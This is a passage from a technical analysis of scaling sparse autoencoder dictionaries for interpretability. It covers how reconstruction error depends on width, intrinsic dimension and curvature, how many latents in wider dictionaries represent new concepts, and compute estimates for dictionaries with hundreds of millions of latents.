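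Intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to rise and fall together in real models, so the team also trained TopK dictionaries on 150 synthetic surfaces in which the two varied independently. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at 4,096 latents, the largest width tested. The dictionaries reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

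Zaher and colleagues call the remaining error a "geometric wall", but an infinitely wide dictionary would have no error, so the wall is better understood as error that falls very slowly over any width a lab could train than as an absolute limit. Modeling it as a floor greatly changes the projected compute. The team fitted the same dictionaries with and without a floor at three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

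| Fit | Width exponent | Extra width to halve the error above the floor | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a floor, all three layers | about 0.39 | 6 times | 19 times |
| No floor, least curved layer | 0.23 | 20 times | 140 times |
| No floor, most curved layer | 0.12 | 320 times | 14,000 times |

The compute column again uses OpenAI's rule for training length. If the error has a floor, a 46-fold saving would remove more than half of the error that extra width can remove, leaving little more to gain. If there is no floor, the error can keep falling, but a 46-fold saving would lower it by only about a quarter at the most curved layer.

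These dictionaries are not enough to determine which fit is right at very large widths. Most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, so the team could fit a floor at just six of the 68 layers. Google also did not increase training length in proportion to width, so the widest dictionaries were furthest from convergence. Most of the points the team discarded as inconsistent came from dictionaries with about 524,000 or a million latents.

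When the width exponent is low, recovering lost quality also takes many more latents. In the one Switch SAE test on Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE with 65,536 latents split among eight experts left 4.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.9% for a TopK dictionary of the same width. A TopK dictionary would match the Switch SAE with about half as many latents if the exponent is 0.23, and with less than a third as many if it is 0.12. At equal quality, the nominal eightfold saving would therefore shrink to between two- and fourfold.

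### How many of the extra latents are new?

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether added latents represent new concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They counted a latent in a wider SAE as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with that of every latent in a narrower SAE. When width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the wider SAE's latents (43%) were new. An earlier post on the work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024), gives the new share as about a third, but its detailed counts also add up to 657.

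Most of the new latents carried information that the narrower SAE lacked. Of the 657, 628 lowered its error when added one at a time. Adding all of them lowered the error by almost 10%, about half of the difference between the two SAEs.

The 43% share of new latents understates the gain from doubling the width, because the wider SAE also had to represent the concepts in the narrower one. If 768 of its 1,536 latents did that, 657 of the other 768 were new and only 111 represented finer versions of old concepts. But later doublings lowered the error by less and less.

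| Latents after doubling | Squared error | Fall from the previous width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 5% |

Leask and colleagues trained every SAE on 300 million tokens, so part of this slowdown may come from undertraining the wider ones.

They also found that some latents in wide SAEs combine simpler concepts. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary, and it split the latent for Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Much of the wide dictionary therefore reuses a far smaller set of parts. Sparsity causes this, because representing a blue square with one latent activates fewer latents than using separate ones for blue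 and square.

Counting new latents becomes less reliable in wide dictionaries. On GPT-2 small, two SAEs of the same width shared 94% of their latents by the 0.7 rule, so chance differences between training runs explain little of the 43%. But Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary on Llama 3 8B recurred when they changed the random starting weights. At that size, most latents could look new in a second run even if the width stayed the same. Any count of new latents in a million-latent dictionary therefore needs a comparison with another dictionary of equal width.

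### Why wider dictionaries could still be worth it

The best argument for more width is that rare concepts barely affect average reconstruction error. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, reconstructing it perfectly improves the average by about one part in a billion. Reconstructing a million such concepts would improve it by only about 0.1%, but a researcher looking for one dangerous chemical might care about exactly those concepts. The flat error curve therefore doesn't show that extra latents are useless.

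Constant-factor savings also help more with finding rare concepts than with lowering error. With sparse kernels and 32 experts, the compute for the dense 16-million-latent example could train a dictionary about 22 times as wide, with roughly 370 million latents, even if training were lengthened to 300 billion tokens. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the wider dictionary would have latents for many concepts that occur once in 400 million tokens, compared with once in 17 million for the dense one. Predicted reconstruction error would fall only from 0.26 to 0.23.

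Other evidence on width is mixed. Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's activity with a prediction from simple text patterns, then measured how well GPT-2 small still performed. Larger and sparser dictionaries preserved more of the model's performance, although the predictions still missed most of what the latents did. On the same model, Leask and colleagues found that the best width for classifying text varied by dataset, and that removing a chosen concept generally worked less well in wider dictionaries.

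The 370-million-latent estimate assumes that all latents stay alive and that no two experts learn the same latent, so the real coverage would be lower. The dictionary would need about 50 TB of memory for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, which would fill more than 600 chips. Those chips would finish the run in about ten days at the A100 speed used earlier.
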